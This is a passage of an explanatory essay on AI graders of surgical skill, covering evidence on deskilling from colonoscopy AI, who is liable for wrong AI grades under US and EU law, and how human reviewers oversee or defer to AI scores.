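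In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that the doctors may have redirected their skill. When software reliably points out polyps, a doctor can spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. They think this shift becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software fails or misleads them. They recommend regular periods with the AI off and separate records of performance with and without it. Redirected effort is plausible, but the study didn't measure whether the doctors had improved at anything else. In a reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

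### Evidence from Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial has since tested how doctors perform after the software is removed. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, had 13 doctors work first without a polyp detector, then with one, then without it again. Seven were inexperienced, having done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more. The table gives the share of their 5,013 colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

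| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Their rate was higher afterwards than at the start, but most of that difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each colonoscopy. This left a 3% increase in the odds, with a confidence interval from 21% lower to 34% higher. The doctors had gained well over a year of experience between the first and last phases, which could have hidden some deskilling. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

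For the experienced doctors, the odds after AI were 7% lower than before, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. The Polish interval ran from 47% lower to 11% lower, so a true fall of 11% to 24% would fit both studies. Unlike the Polish figures, the Norwegian ones leave out polyps smaller than 5 mm, so if the Polish doctors mostly missed small ones, the Norwegian trial wouldn't have detected a similar loss.

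Pedersen and colleagues offer another explanation. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Perhaps doctors who expect help look less carefully and recover once they know none is coming. That would be more a change of habit than a loss of ability, and much easier to reverse.

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a Japanese centre for three years after it installed detection software in half of its examination rooms. In the rooms without AI, doctors whose detection rates started at 25% or more kept improving, while the others showed no significant change. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls these results reassuring but notes that the study excluded beginners and that its team included developers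 of the software.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter on the same data, reports that doctors found significantly more large adenomas without AI than with it, and that their detection rate for invasive cancer was more than twice as high. The letter suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. However, the researchers didn't assign patients at random, so the rooms without AI may have had more patients with serious disease.

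All of these doctors had learned the basics before they used the software, so the studies are weak evidence about never-skilling. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared doctors who trained with a polyp detector with doctors who trained without one. Those who trained with it did better on quality measures in later colonoscopies. This counts against never-skilling, but the study had only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could account for the result.

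### Trainees who wait for the grade

Surgeons have to judge their own work as they operate. They need to notice a loose stitch before finishing, and there may be nobody else in the room who would. Trainees learn this partly by forming an opinion of their work and then finding out whether a more experienced surgeon agrees. An AI grader that scores every stitch immediately lets them skip forming their own opinion. A trainee could do well while receiving scores and still finish training without learning to tell a good stitch from a poor one.

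Greengrass makes a similar argument about diagnosis. An AI system can usefully point out that evidence is missing or that a doctor hasn't ruled out an alternative. It shouldn't declare the doctor's reasoning adequate, because it would then be doing the checking that the doctor needs to practise. An AI grader takes over that checking when it tells a trainee "this was good enough". But the argument is theoretical and explicitly excludes manual skills, so extending it to stitching is an inference.

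Research on how people learn movements provides some support. In 1984 Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter proposed the guidance hypothesis, which is that frequent feedback improves performance during practice but can make learners depend on it, so they do worse when it stops. Some experiments with simple movements have shown this pattern, but later results have been mixed. Learners may also need more feedback for a task as complex as surgery.

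Velicki and colleagues say that the critical test of AI guidance in training is whether trainees still perform well without it. McGill's students took such a test, a final simulated operation without feedback, but performing an operation well is a different ability from judging how well it went. To test trainees' judgement, a training programme could have them score their own videos at the start and end of a year, give a random half of the trainees AI scores in between, and compare everyone's self-scores with scores from blinded experts.

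A programme could also ask trainees to score themselves before they see the AI score. They would still have to judge their own performance, and they would learn more from the feedback. A trainee who expected 20 out of 25 and got 14 would have reason to question their judgement as well as their technique.

This only works if trainees answer honestly. Trainees who know that the programme director can see their self-scores have a reason to give whichever score looks best. Greengrass warns that clinicians may hide their doubts if they think a record of their reasoning could later be used against them, and proposes keeping records made for learning separate from any used to judge people.

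Self-scoring wouldn't prevent mis-skilling, because trainees would still correct themselves towards the grader's opinion. People who have worked with a biased AI system may keep making its errors when they work alone. The human raters for SAIS marked down a third grip on the needle, so trainees who practised with the system might come to believe that a third grip is always bad technique.

### Abilities that practitioners stop using

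The argument that AI grading causes deskilling is weaker for practising surgeons, because a grader doesn't stop them from using the skills they already have. A surgeon scored only on suturing still has to identify the ducts, control bleeding and decide whether to carry on.

The abilities most at risk are those that surgeons can avoid using. If a grader gives low scores to keyhole operations that the surgeon converts to open surgery, surgeons might send more of their difficult patients to colleagues and do fewer open operations. After several years they would be out of practice and less able to convert safely when a patient suddenly needed it. Each step is plausible, but this is inference. Velicki and colleagues likewise regard the loss of manual skill from AI in cardiac surgery generally as a plausible hazard, not yet an established one. They want training programmes to measure unaided competence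 directly, using simulations in which devices fail, the AI gives wrong prompts or the surgeon has to convert in an emergency.

Hospitals would need such a test because a score can't fall when someone gets worse at something it doesn't measure. The Polish detection rate, for example, left out sessile serrated lesions, which can also turn into cancer and look quite different from ordinary adenomas. In the published reply, Budzyń and co-authors agree that deskilling could be worse for these lesions because finding them takes more mental effort, but their study can't confirm it.

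### Examiners who no longer rate

One reason to use an AI grader is to save experts' time, so experts will almost certainly rate fewer videos if hospitals adopt it widely. It is less certain that they would then get worse at rating. Training seems to matter, since agreement among Japan's referees improved after new criteria and meetings to settle on a common standard. But that doesn't show how long the benefit lasts once people stop rating.

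Loss of skill among examiners would affect the AI grader more than loss among trainees or practitioners, because developers train and test graders on expert ratings. When surgeons adopt a new instrument or technique, the old ratings may no longer apply. Experts then have to decide what good work looks like and rate enough operations to retrain and retest the grader. Surgeons who haven't rated anyone for ten years may still operate well but apply the rating scale inconsistently, and younger surgeons may never have learned to use it.

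Experts who are out of practice would also make a failing grader harder to catch. Suppose the grader reaches the correct verdict with probability g, a human rater does so with probability a, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the share of videos on which they agree is:

ga + (1 − g)(1 − a)

The table shows what a hospital would find if a change in surgical technique lowered the grader's accuracy from 80% to 70%. The 81% is the earlier estimate for Japan's urology referees and is probably somewhat high. The 70% for raters out of practice is only an illustration.

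| Human raters | Agreement before | Agreement after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| In practice (right 81% of the time) | 68.6% | 62.4% | 6.2 points |
| Out of practice (right 70% of the time) | 62.0% | 58.0% | 4.0 points |

The hospital would have to check about two and a half times as many videos to detect the smaller fall as reliably. It would also struggle to tell whether agreement had fallen because the grader or the raters had got worse.

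New examiners who learned to rate by studying the grader's scores could become mis-skilled and hide the grader's errors completely. They would agree with the grader more often, which would reassure the hospital even though neither the examiners nor the grader had become more accurate. If developers then trained the next grader on these examiners' ratings, they would be copying the old grader's mistakes and treating them as expert judgement.

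Keeping examiners in practice may not take much work. Japan's 42 urology referees judged only about seven videos a year each. If AI did most of the grading, the same number of referees could get as much practice from about 150 videos a year, with each video sent to two referees. Their ratings would also serve as a check on the AI grader. Seven videos a year may be too few, given that these referees disagreed about nearly a third of them. But surgeons also use their judgement whenever they operate or teach, so they would probably start applying the scale inconsistently well before they lost the ability to recognise good surgery.

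### Skills that grading could build

For many trainees, the alternative to an AI grader is very little feedback. Reviewing just 20 minutes of video from each of the 850 operations required of an American general surgery trainee would take a teacher about 283 hours. Velicki and colleagues describe deliberate practice as repeating a defined task with immediate feedback, correction and another assessment. Few teachers have time to provide that for hundreds of operations. A trainee who gets an AI score for each operation has hundreds of chances to compare it with their own opinion, and could become better at judging their work than trainees are now.

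The pooled trials of AI tutoring offer modest support for this. Experts rated the tutored students slightly higher, but the result depended heavily on one study. In the Norwegian trial, AI help raised the inexperienced doctors' detection rate while they had it but produced no clear lasting improvement, which is a reason not to expect too much. However, a grader that explained what was wrong with a stitch might teach more than a polyp detector, which only marks the polyp.

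AI graders might also improve experts' ratings by giving them measurements that are hard to make by eye, such as how far each hand travelled. Velicki and colleagues describe a 2026 feasibility study of suturing and knot-tying in which hand-tracking data, combined with the time taken and conventional assessment, improved predictions of how experienced people were. The improvement came from combining the data statistically, so it doesn't show that human raters would use the measurements well, and experience is a poor measure of competence. The McGill trial is a little more relevant, because students did better during practice with a teacher who could see the AI system's alerts than with the AI tutor alone. But the teacher used the data to teach, and examiners might use it differently.

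Examiners who see the measurements before forming an opinion may defer to them. A board could avoid this by having examiners enter a score before they see the measurements and letting them revise it afterwards. By keeping both scores, the board could check whether the revised ones agreed better with other examiners' ratings and with patients' outcomes. The examiners would also stay in practice, because each would still have to judge the operation unaided.

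## Who answers for a wrong grade

Before an AI grade affected a surgeon's career or a patient's care, a developer would build the grader, a certifying board would use it in an examination, a hospital would decide whether the surgeon may operate there, and someone would sign that decision. No surgical board works this way yet, but courts have already dealt with similar divisions of responsibility in schools, lending and hiring.

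### One wrong fail and one wrong pass

Suppose Dr A, a competent left-handed surgeon, submits a video to a board that uses an AI grader. The developer trained the grader on 60 surgeons, only two of them left-handed, and the grader gives A low marks for hand positions. A scores 58, below the pass mark of 60. A senior surgeon signs the result after reading a one-page summary, and A's hospital stops A from doing the operation alone.

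Dr B works smoothly but tends to cut before identifying the ducts. The grader doesn't score that habit, so B gets 68. The same senior surgeon signs the certificate, another hospital relies on it, and B later cuts a patient's common bile duct.

| | What they knew | What they could check | What they could put right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Who was in the training data | Error rates for left-handed surgeons | Retrain the grader and warn every customer |
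| Board | The pass mark and everyone's scores | A sample of videos, using blinded experts | Change A's result and test B's judgement separately |
| Hospital | Colleagues' opinions and patients' outcomes | How A and B operate on its own patients | Let A operate again and supervise B |
| Signatory | The one-page summary | The video, given access and time | Refuse to sign |

The people who know about a problem often can't fix it. A's hospital may know that A operates well but can't change the grade, while the developer could change the grader but has never heard of A. Everyone involved can also honestly point to someone else. The developer only supplied a score, the board used a tested product, the hospital relied on a certificate, and the signatory had no reason for doubt. Pearson gave a similar reply when an Irish vet failed its English test.

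The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For A, that party is probably the developer, which could have tested the grader on left-handed surgeons once on behalf of all its customers. For B, it is probably the board, which certified surgeons using a score that left out anatomy. If the developer had sold the score as a full measure of competence, it would deserve much of the blame for B too.

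A wrong fail is also easier to discover, because A has every reason to dispute the result and B has none.

### Scores that Houston's teachers couldn't check

From 2011 the Houston school district rated many teachers partly on how much their students' test results improved. It used EVAAS, a statistical model owned by the software company SAS. EVAAS is simpler than a grader of surgical video, and it measured students' results instead of teachers' classroom work. But the district was in much the same position as a hospital that buys an AI grader, because it acted on scores it couldn't check. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas described how the system worked in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017).

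EVAAS compared the growth in a teacher's students' test scores with the state average. The district then sorted teachers by an index:

Teacher Gain Index = value-added score / standard error

An index below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five categories. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 23 in every 1,000 teachers whose students really grow at the average rate would fall below −2 by chance. The teachers' expert pointed out that −2.01 and −1.99 are not meaningfully different, yet they led to different ratings.

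From 2012 to 2014, student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal. In 2012 the district made low value-added scores a reason not to renew a contract, and set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Over the next few years, between 20% and 25% of those teachers left each year.

The district admitted that it never audited SAS's scores and that teachers couldn't reproduce their own. The teachers' expert couldn't reproduce them either, despite having much more access to the code than any teacher. The district also told teachers that it couldn't correct one score without paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's score.

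The court relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. The laboratory's samples no longer existed, so the controllers couldn't have them retested, and an appeal court ruled that this was unfair. The Houston court applied the same principle to the teachers. It said SAS could keep its trade secrets, but the remedy for using secret scores in this way was to overturn the district's policy.

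This ruling let the teachers' claim continue but was not a final judgment. The district settled in October 2017, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). The teachers' union AFT says in *Federal Suit Settlement* that the district agreed not to use value-added scores to dismiss teachers who couldn't independently test or challenge their scores. The district also paid $237,000 in legal costs.

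The teachers lost their other claims, including that the scores had no rational connection with good teaching. The court held that the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools", and one of the teachers' own experts had accepted that the scores were correlated with effectiveness, at least as standardised tests measure it. The ruling therefore protects a right to check that a score is correct by the grader's own rules, which is much narrower than a right to a valid score. With only that right, Dr A could have the video graded again and learn only that the software had worked as designed.

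The constitutional right also applies only against public bodies, such as school districts, public hospitals and state medical boards. The American Board of Surgery is private, so a surgeon who failed its examination would usually have to rely on the board's appeal rules, contract law or the fairly limited review that some state courts offer.

One of Houston's practical problems should be easier to solve in surgery, because rerunning a finished video grader on A's operation doesn't change anyone else's score. But the board would have to keep the original video and the exact version of the software, or the second run might test something different.

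### Misread grades in residency applications

Software can also harm someone by misreporting a grade that a human assessor gave correctly. American medical students apply for residency with transcripts that show their grades in clerkships, which are placements in hospital departments. From July 2025, the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) gave residency programmes that used its application service free access to Cortex, an application-review platform made by the company Thalamus.

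Cortex reads clerkship grades from PDFs and adds percentiles so that programmes can compare students from different schools. This is useful because schools use more than 40 grading scales, and some give honours to nearly everyone. Thalamus' *Cortex Core Clerkship Grades and Transcript Normalization* (2025), published on 6 October, acknowledged reports that some of the grades Cortex displayed were wrong. Ten days later, Thalamus' *A Community Update on Cortex Transcript Normalization* (2025) blamed poor-quality or badly aligned documents and said that the official transcripts, which reviewers could also open, had always been correct.

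Thalamus removed the disputed grades from display until it could confirm them. It ran the affected transcripts through three OpenAI models and compared the results with the grades in the school's written evaluation of the student. It also checked the output against about 20,000 other grades, and reported that Cortex was now more than 99.3% accurate. If an applicant has seven clerkship grades and errors are independent, 99.3% accuracy would leave about 5% of applicants with at least one wrong grade. The real share may be lower, because a badly scanned transcript probably produces several errors for one applicant.

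Thalamus said it had received only 10 reports of inaccuracies among more than 4,000 customer inquiries. These figures don't show how common errors were, because the 4,000 were inquiries, not grades, and applicants couldn't see what Cortex displayed about them. Thalamus added that in every reported case the reviewers had found the right grade in the official documents, but reviewers who didn't notice an error couldn't have reported it.

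The harm may still have been small. Programmes couldn't use these grades to filter or automatically reject applicants, and by mid-October only about 10% of programmes had used Cortex to evaluate and select applicants. Thalamus said there was no evidence that the errors had affected anyone's interviews.

It chose not to email every applicant, to avoid causing unnecessary panic, and later apologised to those who would have liked to know. It also promised a portal, due by the season that began in July 2026, where applicants and schools could check how Cortex displayed their grades. Such a portal would have been useful from the start, because applicants know their own grades and have the strongest reason to look for mistakes.

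Thalamus urged reviewers to check the grades against the official transcript. But the AAMC had told programmes that Cortex cut screening time by an average of 50%, and checking every grade would use up some of the time saved.

### What a signature can settle

Hospitals and boards may hope to settle who is responsible for a wrong AI grade by having a qualified person sign every grade. That person can be held responsible for a mistake only if they had the time, evidence, ability and authority to disagree.

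Watching 1,000 one-hour videos takes 1,000 hours. Spending five minutes on each takes about 83 hours, but five minutes is only long enough to read a score sheet and watch a clip or two, and Dr B's failure to identify the ducts might occur anywhere in the hour. A board that bought the grader to save experts' time will be reluctant to pay for the full 1,000 hours.

The signatory also needs the recording, the score for each item and an account of what the grader can't assess. Someone who watched all of A's operation might think it was good but assume the software had detected a subtle fault. They would trust their own view more if they knew the software's training data included only two left-handed surgeons.

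Even a signatory with plenty of time and evidence may not be much more accurate than the grader. Suppose the grader is right 80% of the time, the signatory is right 81% of the time (the estimate for Japan's urology referees), and their mistakes are independent. They disagree on about 31% of videos, and the signatory is right in only 52% of those disagreements. Letting the signatory overrule the grader whenever they disagree raises accuracy from 80% to 81%. Adding a second human judge and taking the majority of the three verdicts raises it to about 90%.

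The Houston school district argued that a hearing officer had the authority to ignore a teacher's score, but the court did not believe anyone could do so freely when official policy used that score to define an ineffective teacher. The district also judged its principals on whether it met its goal for removing such teachers. A surgeon who signs grades may face subtler pressure to accept a fail. If they overrule it and a patient later comes to harm, they will have to explain why they ignored the warning, but if they accept a fail that was wrong, they can blame the software.

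The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control a "moral crumple zone". A signatory who lacks any of the four things is close to being one. A signatory who has all four should answer for their own judgement. The developer should still answer for defects that no signatory could detect, and the board should answer for choosing the grader and the pass mark.

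### What a fair appeal requires

The Houston court listed the minimum protections that earlier rulings give public school teachers facing dismissal. Teachers must receive the reasons in enough detail that they can show any error, along with the names and testimony of the witnesses against them. They must also get a hearing within a reasonable time, before a tribunal with relevant expertise and no apparent bias. These rules are meant for cases with human witnesses, so a board that uses AI grades would have to adapt them.

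Surgeons need to know beforehand that an AI system will grade them, and afterwards that it did. Otherwise, they may not realise there is anything unusual to challenge.

The reasons have to be specific enough to test. "Low efficiency" is too vague, because A can't tell which movements lowered the score. A useful explanation would give the score for each item, the pass mark and the moments in the video that counted most. Those moments may not fully explain the grade, so the board should also disclose how often the grader makes mistakes and whom the developer tested it on.

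A also needs the recording in the form the grader received. If the software cut the video into clips or reduced its quality, the graded version might be missing important moments that the original shows. A's own expert should be able to watch both versions and have the grader run again.

Finally, someone has to judge the operation afresh without seeing the AI grade. If reviewers know they are handling an appeal against a fail, they know roughly what the grade was. The board can avoid this by mixing appeal videos with others, including some that passed.

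The quality of this fresh judgement depends on how many people give it. In the earlier example of 1,000 surgeons, an AI grader flagged 82 who were below standard and 60 who were competent. The table shows what would happen if all 142 appealed to blinded referees who are each right 81% of the time and make independent mistakes.

| Who hears the appeal | Competent surgeons cleared | Below-standard surgeons cleared | Videos to watch |
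|---|---|---|---|
| One referee | 49 of 60 | 16 of 82 | 142 |
| Majority of three referees | 54 of 60 | 8 of 82 | 426 |

The panel of three does better on both counts. It takes 426 viewings, far fewer than the 2,000 needed for two referees to initially judge all 1,000 surgeons. But the panel's advantage would be smaller with real referees, because their mistakes wouldn't be fully independent.

A successful appeal should also lead the board to look for similar cases. If the grader marked A down for being left-handed, it has probably done the same to others who didn't appeal. The board could ask the developer to find them and have experts watch their videos again.

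Appeals do not correct wrong passes. In the same example, the grader passes 858 surgeons, of whom 18 are below standard. A random check of 100 passes would include only about two of those 18. Hospitals would find more by also reviewing surgeons whose patients have unexpected complications or whose colleagues raise concerns.

### European law

The high-risk categories in the European Union's AI Act include AI systems that evaluate learning outcomes in education and vocational training, and systems that monitor and evaluate people's performance at work. A system that a hospital used to score its surgeons would probably fall into the second category. A specialist board's system is a less certain case, because the board may be neither an employer nor a training institution.

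The Act exempts some systems in these categories if they only do minor or preparatory work, but never if they profile people. EU data protection law defines profiling to include automated evaluation of someone's performance at work, so a developer would struggle to argue that a system that grades surgeons is exempt.

Developers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, document how the systems work and build them to keep logs, all of which would help someone appealing a grade. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the categories that cover education and work. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that significantly affects them. That right depends on the same categories, so a surgeon can't safely count on it before December 2027.

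For now, a surgeon in Europe has stronger protection under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 generally gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

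In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for a board to argue that a signature takes it outside Article 22 because a person made the final decision. The case involved SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after getting a low SCHUFA score. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and roughly how it worked, but kept the details secret and said that its customers made the decisions.

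The court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could avoid Article 22 because it didn't decide on the loan, while the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. The same reasoning could apply to the developer of an AI grader if a board nearly always follows its scores. It is less likely to apply if experts watch each video and often reach a different verdict, though the court didn't say exactly how much reliance counts as drawing strongly on a score.

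In February 2025 the court also dealt with trade secrets, in an Austrian case about someone who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. It held that people are entitled to an explanation they can understand of how the system used their data to reach the result. A company that wants to keep some of this secret must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. The Houston court left SAS's trade secrets protected and focused on the district's policy, but under the European approach the surgeon may get part of the explanation.

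Patients may have a separate claim against the developer. A new EU directive on product liability, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and allows claims for injury. B's patient would still have to show that the grader was defective and that the defect led to the injury, which would be difficult because a board, a hospital and a surgeon were all involved between the grade and the injury. The directive wouldn't help A, because it doesn't cover a wrong fail that leads only to lost earnings.

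### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case on the liability of companies that supply such software is about hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and says every employer rejected him. He sued Workday in February 2023, claiming that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). Workday denies this and says its customers make the decisions.

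In January 2024 the court dismissed the first version of Mobley's claim against Workday, which treated the company as an employment agency. In July it allowed him to argue instead that Workday was an agent of the employers. According to the law firm Proskauer, Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers handed Workday part of their traditional job of rejecting applicants or choosing them for interview. The law firm Duane Morris notes in *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit* that employers can't avoid liability by delegating hiring to someone else. An agent can also be liable in its own right.

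The court rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate, but let the case continue on the theory of disparate impact, which covers neutral-looking practices that put a protected group at a disadvantage (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss most of the newer claims (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). One of these is that the software can reject people because of indirect signs of disability or illness, such as gaps in their employment. An AI that grades surgeons might similarly penalise a way of moving that results from a disability and doesn't harm patients.

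The dispute is now about whether applicants can sue as a group. The plaintiffs asked for class certification on 14 September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November Workday opposed certification and asked the judge to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

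Workday argues there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of those 15,000 people. Each employer chooses whether to switch the features on. Of the employers discussed in the filings, 112 had used one and nearly 500 had not, and Workday says applicants reported the same rejections or silence from both groups. These are the company's arguments, not findings by the court, but they show why it matters that applicants are told whether software scored them. Those who don't know will struggle to prove that it treated them unfairly.

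A win for the plaintiffs would help only some surgeons. Discrimination law wouldn't cover a grader that made random mistakes about everyone. Many American surgeons also work independently and operate at hospitals that don't employ them, which can put them outside employment law. Courts have generally been reluctant to treat a body that only licenses or certifies people as their employer.

### Surgeons' hearings and patients' lawsuits

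The Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986 gives a surgeon some protection in a dispute with an American hospital. The Act shields hospitals from most damages claims over decisions about a doctor's competence, but only if they make a reasonable effort to find the facts and follow a fair procedure. The procedure counts as fair if the hospital gives the surgeon written reasons and a hearing where the surgeon can have a lawyer, present evidence and cross-examine witnesses.

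Nobody can cross-examine an AI grader. A surgeon could question the person who signed a decision based on the grade, but that person may know little about how the software produced it. A hospital that relied on the grade alone might also find it hard to argue that it made a reasonable effort to find the facts, although courts don't seem to have tested this yet.

If a hospital restricts a surgeon's permission to operate for more than 30 days because of concerns about competence, it must report this to the National Practitioner Data Bank. Other hospitals have to consult the data bank when the surgeon applies to work there, so a restriction based on a wrong failing grade could count against the surgeon for years.

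Patients can sometimes sue the hospital as well as the surgeon. Most American states recognise some form of negligent credentialing, which means letting a doctor practise without taking reasonable care to check their competence. The patient usually has to show that the surgeon's negligence caused the injury and that a careful hospital wouldn't have let the surgeon operate. In a 1981 Wisconsin case, the court held a hospital liable for appointing an orthopaedic surgeon without checking his application, which contained false statements. Other hospitals had already restricted or refused him.

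AI scores could make such claims easier or harder to win. A hospital that ignored a long series of low scores would look careless. But if B had high scores, the hospital could argue that it had checked B's technique more thoroughly than most hospitals do. The patient's lawyers would answer that the scores didn't cover anatomy and that the hospital should have known this.

To make either argument, someone has to get the evidence into court. Nearly every state has a peer-review privilege, which keeps a hospital committee's discussions of a doctor's work out of malpractice cases so that doctors can criticise each other honestly. The privilege usually doesn't cover records that exist independently of the committee, so a hospital can't hide a patient's ordinary medical records by sending the committee a copy.

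A patient can normally get the video of their operation if the hospital keeps it in their medical record. If the hospital made the video only for a peer-review committee, it may be privileged, depending on the state and the hospital's rules. Once a hospital expects a lawsuit, it generally has to preserve any relevant recordings it still has. Before then, it may be free to delete recordings on a regular schedule, and a hospital worried about lawsuits has a reason to delete them early.

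An AI score is more likely to be privileged if the committee asked for it. The case for privilege is weaker if the software scores every operation automatically and sends the result to the surgeon or the developer, because the score then exists whether or not a committee meets. Few courts have had to decide this.

A plaintiff who obtains the score may not be able to present it to a jury. In federal court and many states, a judge first has to consider whether the method behind expert evidence is reliable, including whether anyone has tested it and how often it is wrong. Courts also generally don't allow evidence that a surgeon did poorly in other operations if it is offered only to suggest that they were careless in this one. Scores from earlier operations are much more relevant to a negligent credentialing claim, which depends on what the hospital knew or should have known.

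The privilege can hurt the hospital too. In a 2007 gastric bypass case, the defendants objected that confidentiality would make it hard for hospitals to defend themselves against claims of negligent credentialing, but the Minnesota Supreme Court still recognised such claims. If B's hospital had let B operate partly because of a committee's review of good AI scores, the rules that kept the patient's lawyers from seeing that review might also stop the hospital from using it in its defence.

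## AI systems in the oversight of people

An institution that uses an AI grader has to decide what role people will play. People could make every decision and use the grader only for teaching, or they could act on its scores without watching any of the work. This choice affects which mistakes people can correct, even if the software stays the same.

### Five arrangements for one certificate

Suppose a surgical board has 1,000 candidates for a certificate, each of whom submits one video. It could use an AI grader in five ways:

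- Coach: the grader gives surgeons feedback while they train, and human examiners decide who passes without seeing its scores.
- Screen before human review: the grader scores every video, and an examiner watches only the ones it fails.
- Second rater: the grader and one examiner score every video separately, and another examiner settles any disagreement.
- Verdict with appeal: the board issues the grader's verdict, and an examiner watches the video only if the surgeon objects.
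- Continuous monitoring: the grader scores every operation after the surgeon has the certificate, and a hospital manager acts on low scores.

The table compares the first four arrangements, assuming that 100 of the candidates are below standard, the grader and each examiner are right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. In the coaching arrangement, two examiners watch each video and a third settles disagreements. In the appeal arrangement, competent surgeons who fail always appeal, and half of the below-standard surgeons who fail do too.

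| Arrangement | Who decides | Competent surgeons failed | Below-standard surgeons passed | Viewings by examiners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coach | Examiners | 94 | 10 | 2,320 |
| Screen | The grader for passes, an examiner for the rest | 36 | 36 | 260 |
| Second rater | Examiner and grader, or another examiner if they disagree | 94 | 10 | 1,320 |
| Verdict with appeal | The grader, or an examiner if the surgeon appeals | 36 | 28 | 220 |

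The second-rater arrangement does as well as the all-human one and saves 1,000 viewings. Screening and appeals fail fewer competent surgeons, because an examiner can clear them, but also pass about three times as many below-standard surgeons, because nobody checks the videos the grader passes.

Continuous monitoring doesn't fit in the table because it isn't a single decision. It is the only arrangement that could detect a surgeon getting worse after certification, but scoring more operations doesn't correct a mistake that the grader makes every time.

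Some graders' mistakes are of that kind. In the earlier example, the grader wrongly marked down the left-handed Dr A and missed Dr B's habit of cutting before identifying the ducts. If the grader is used as a coach, it might push A to change a harmless technique and give B no warning, but the examiners could still judge both correctly. If it screens videos for an examiner, the examiner watches A's video but never B's. If doctors can appeal their grades, A can object but B has no reason to. If it monitors doctors over time, A's repeated low scores would look like strong evidence, while B would seem safe until a patient was injured.

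In the second-rater arrangement, an examiner watches both videos, but this helps only if the examiner disagrees with the grader. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye photographs, likewise notes that arbitration can't correct an AI system's error if the human readers share it. In the example, the examiner and the grader are both wrong about 40 of the 1,000 surgeons, and nobody looks at those videos again.

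### Whether reviewers correct a wrong grade

These figures depend on examiners making up their own minds. An experiment with teachers suggests that examiners may not do so if they can see the grade first. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a mark of 5 out of 10 and asked what mark it deserved. The 5 was always wrong, and the teachers could work out the right mark from a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct.

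The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark of 5 and others that an AI system had. They also varied the work so that the right mark was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others. The table shows how far, on average, the teachers' own marks were from the right one. The figures for the lenient mark come from Silicon Canals, which examined the paper's results in detail.

| Suggested mark | Said to come from a colleague | Said to come from an AI system |
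|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 for work worth 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (5 for work worth 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Goulas and colleagues report that when a mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI system. The AI label made the error 22% larger in a model that adjusts for differences between teachers, while the plain averages differ by about 14%. When the mark was too lenient, the difference between the labels could easily have arisen by chance.

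Seeing a wrong mark on the screen affected teachers more than the label saying who had given it. Whatever the label said, they removed only about half of a three-point error that they could have found by counting ticks. Some of the remaining error may reflect their own marking habits, since no group regraded this work without a suggested mark.

The teachers' distrust of AI didn't protect students from its harsh grading. Dolan (2026) reports in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* that the teachers rated the AI grader as less fair and less competent than a colleague, yet left more of its harsh error in place. Goulas and colleagues think teachers took harshness as a sign of ability. But the researchers asked about the grader's ability after the teachers had graded, so some teachers may have rated it highly to justify leaving its mark unchanged.

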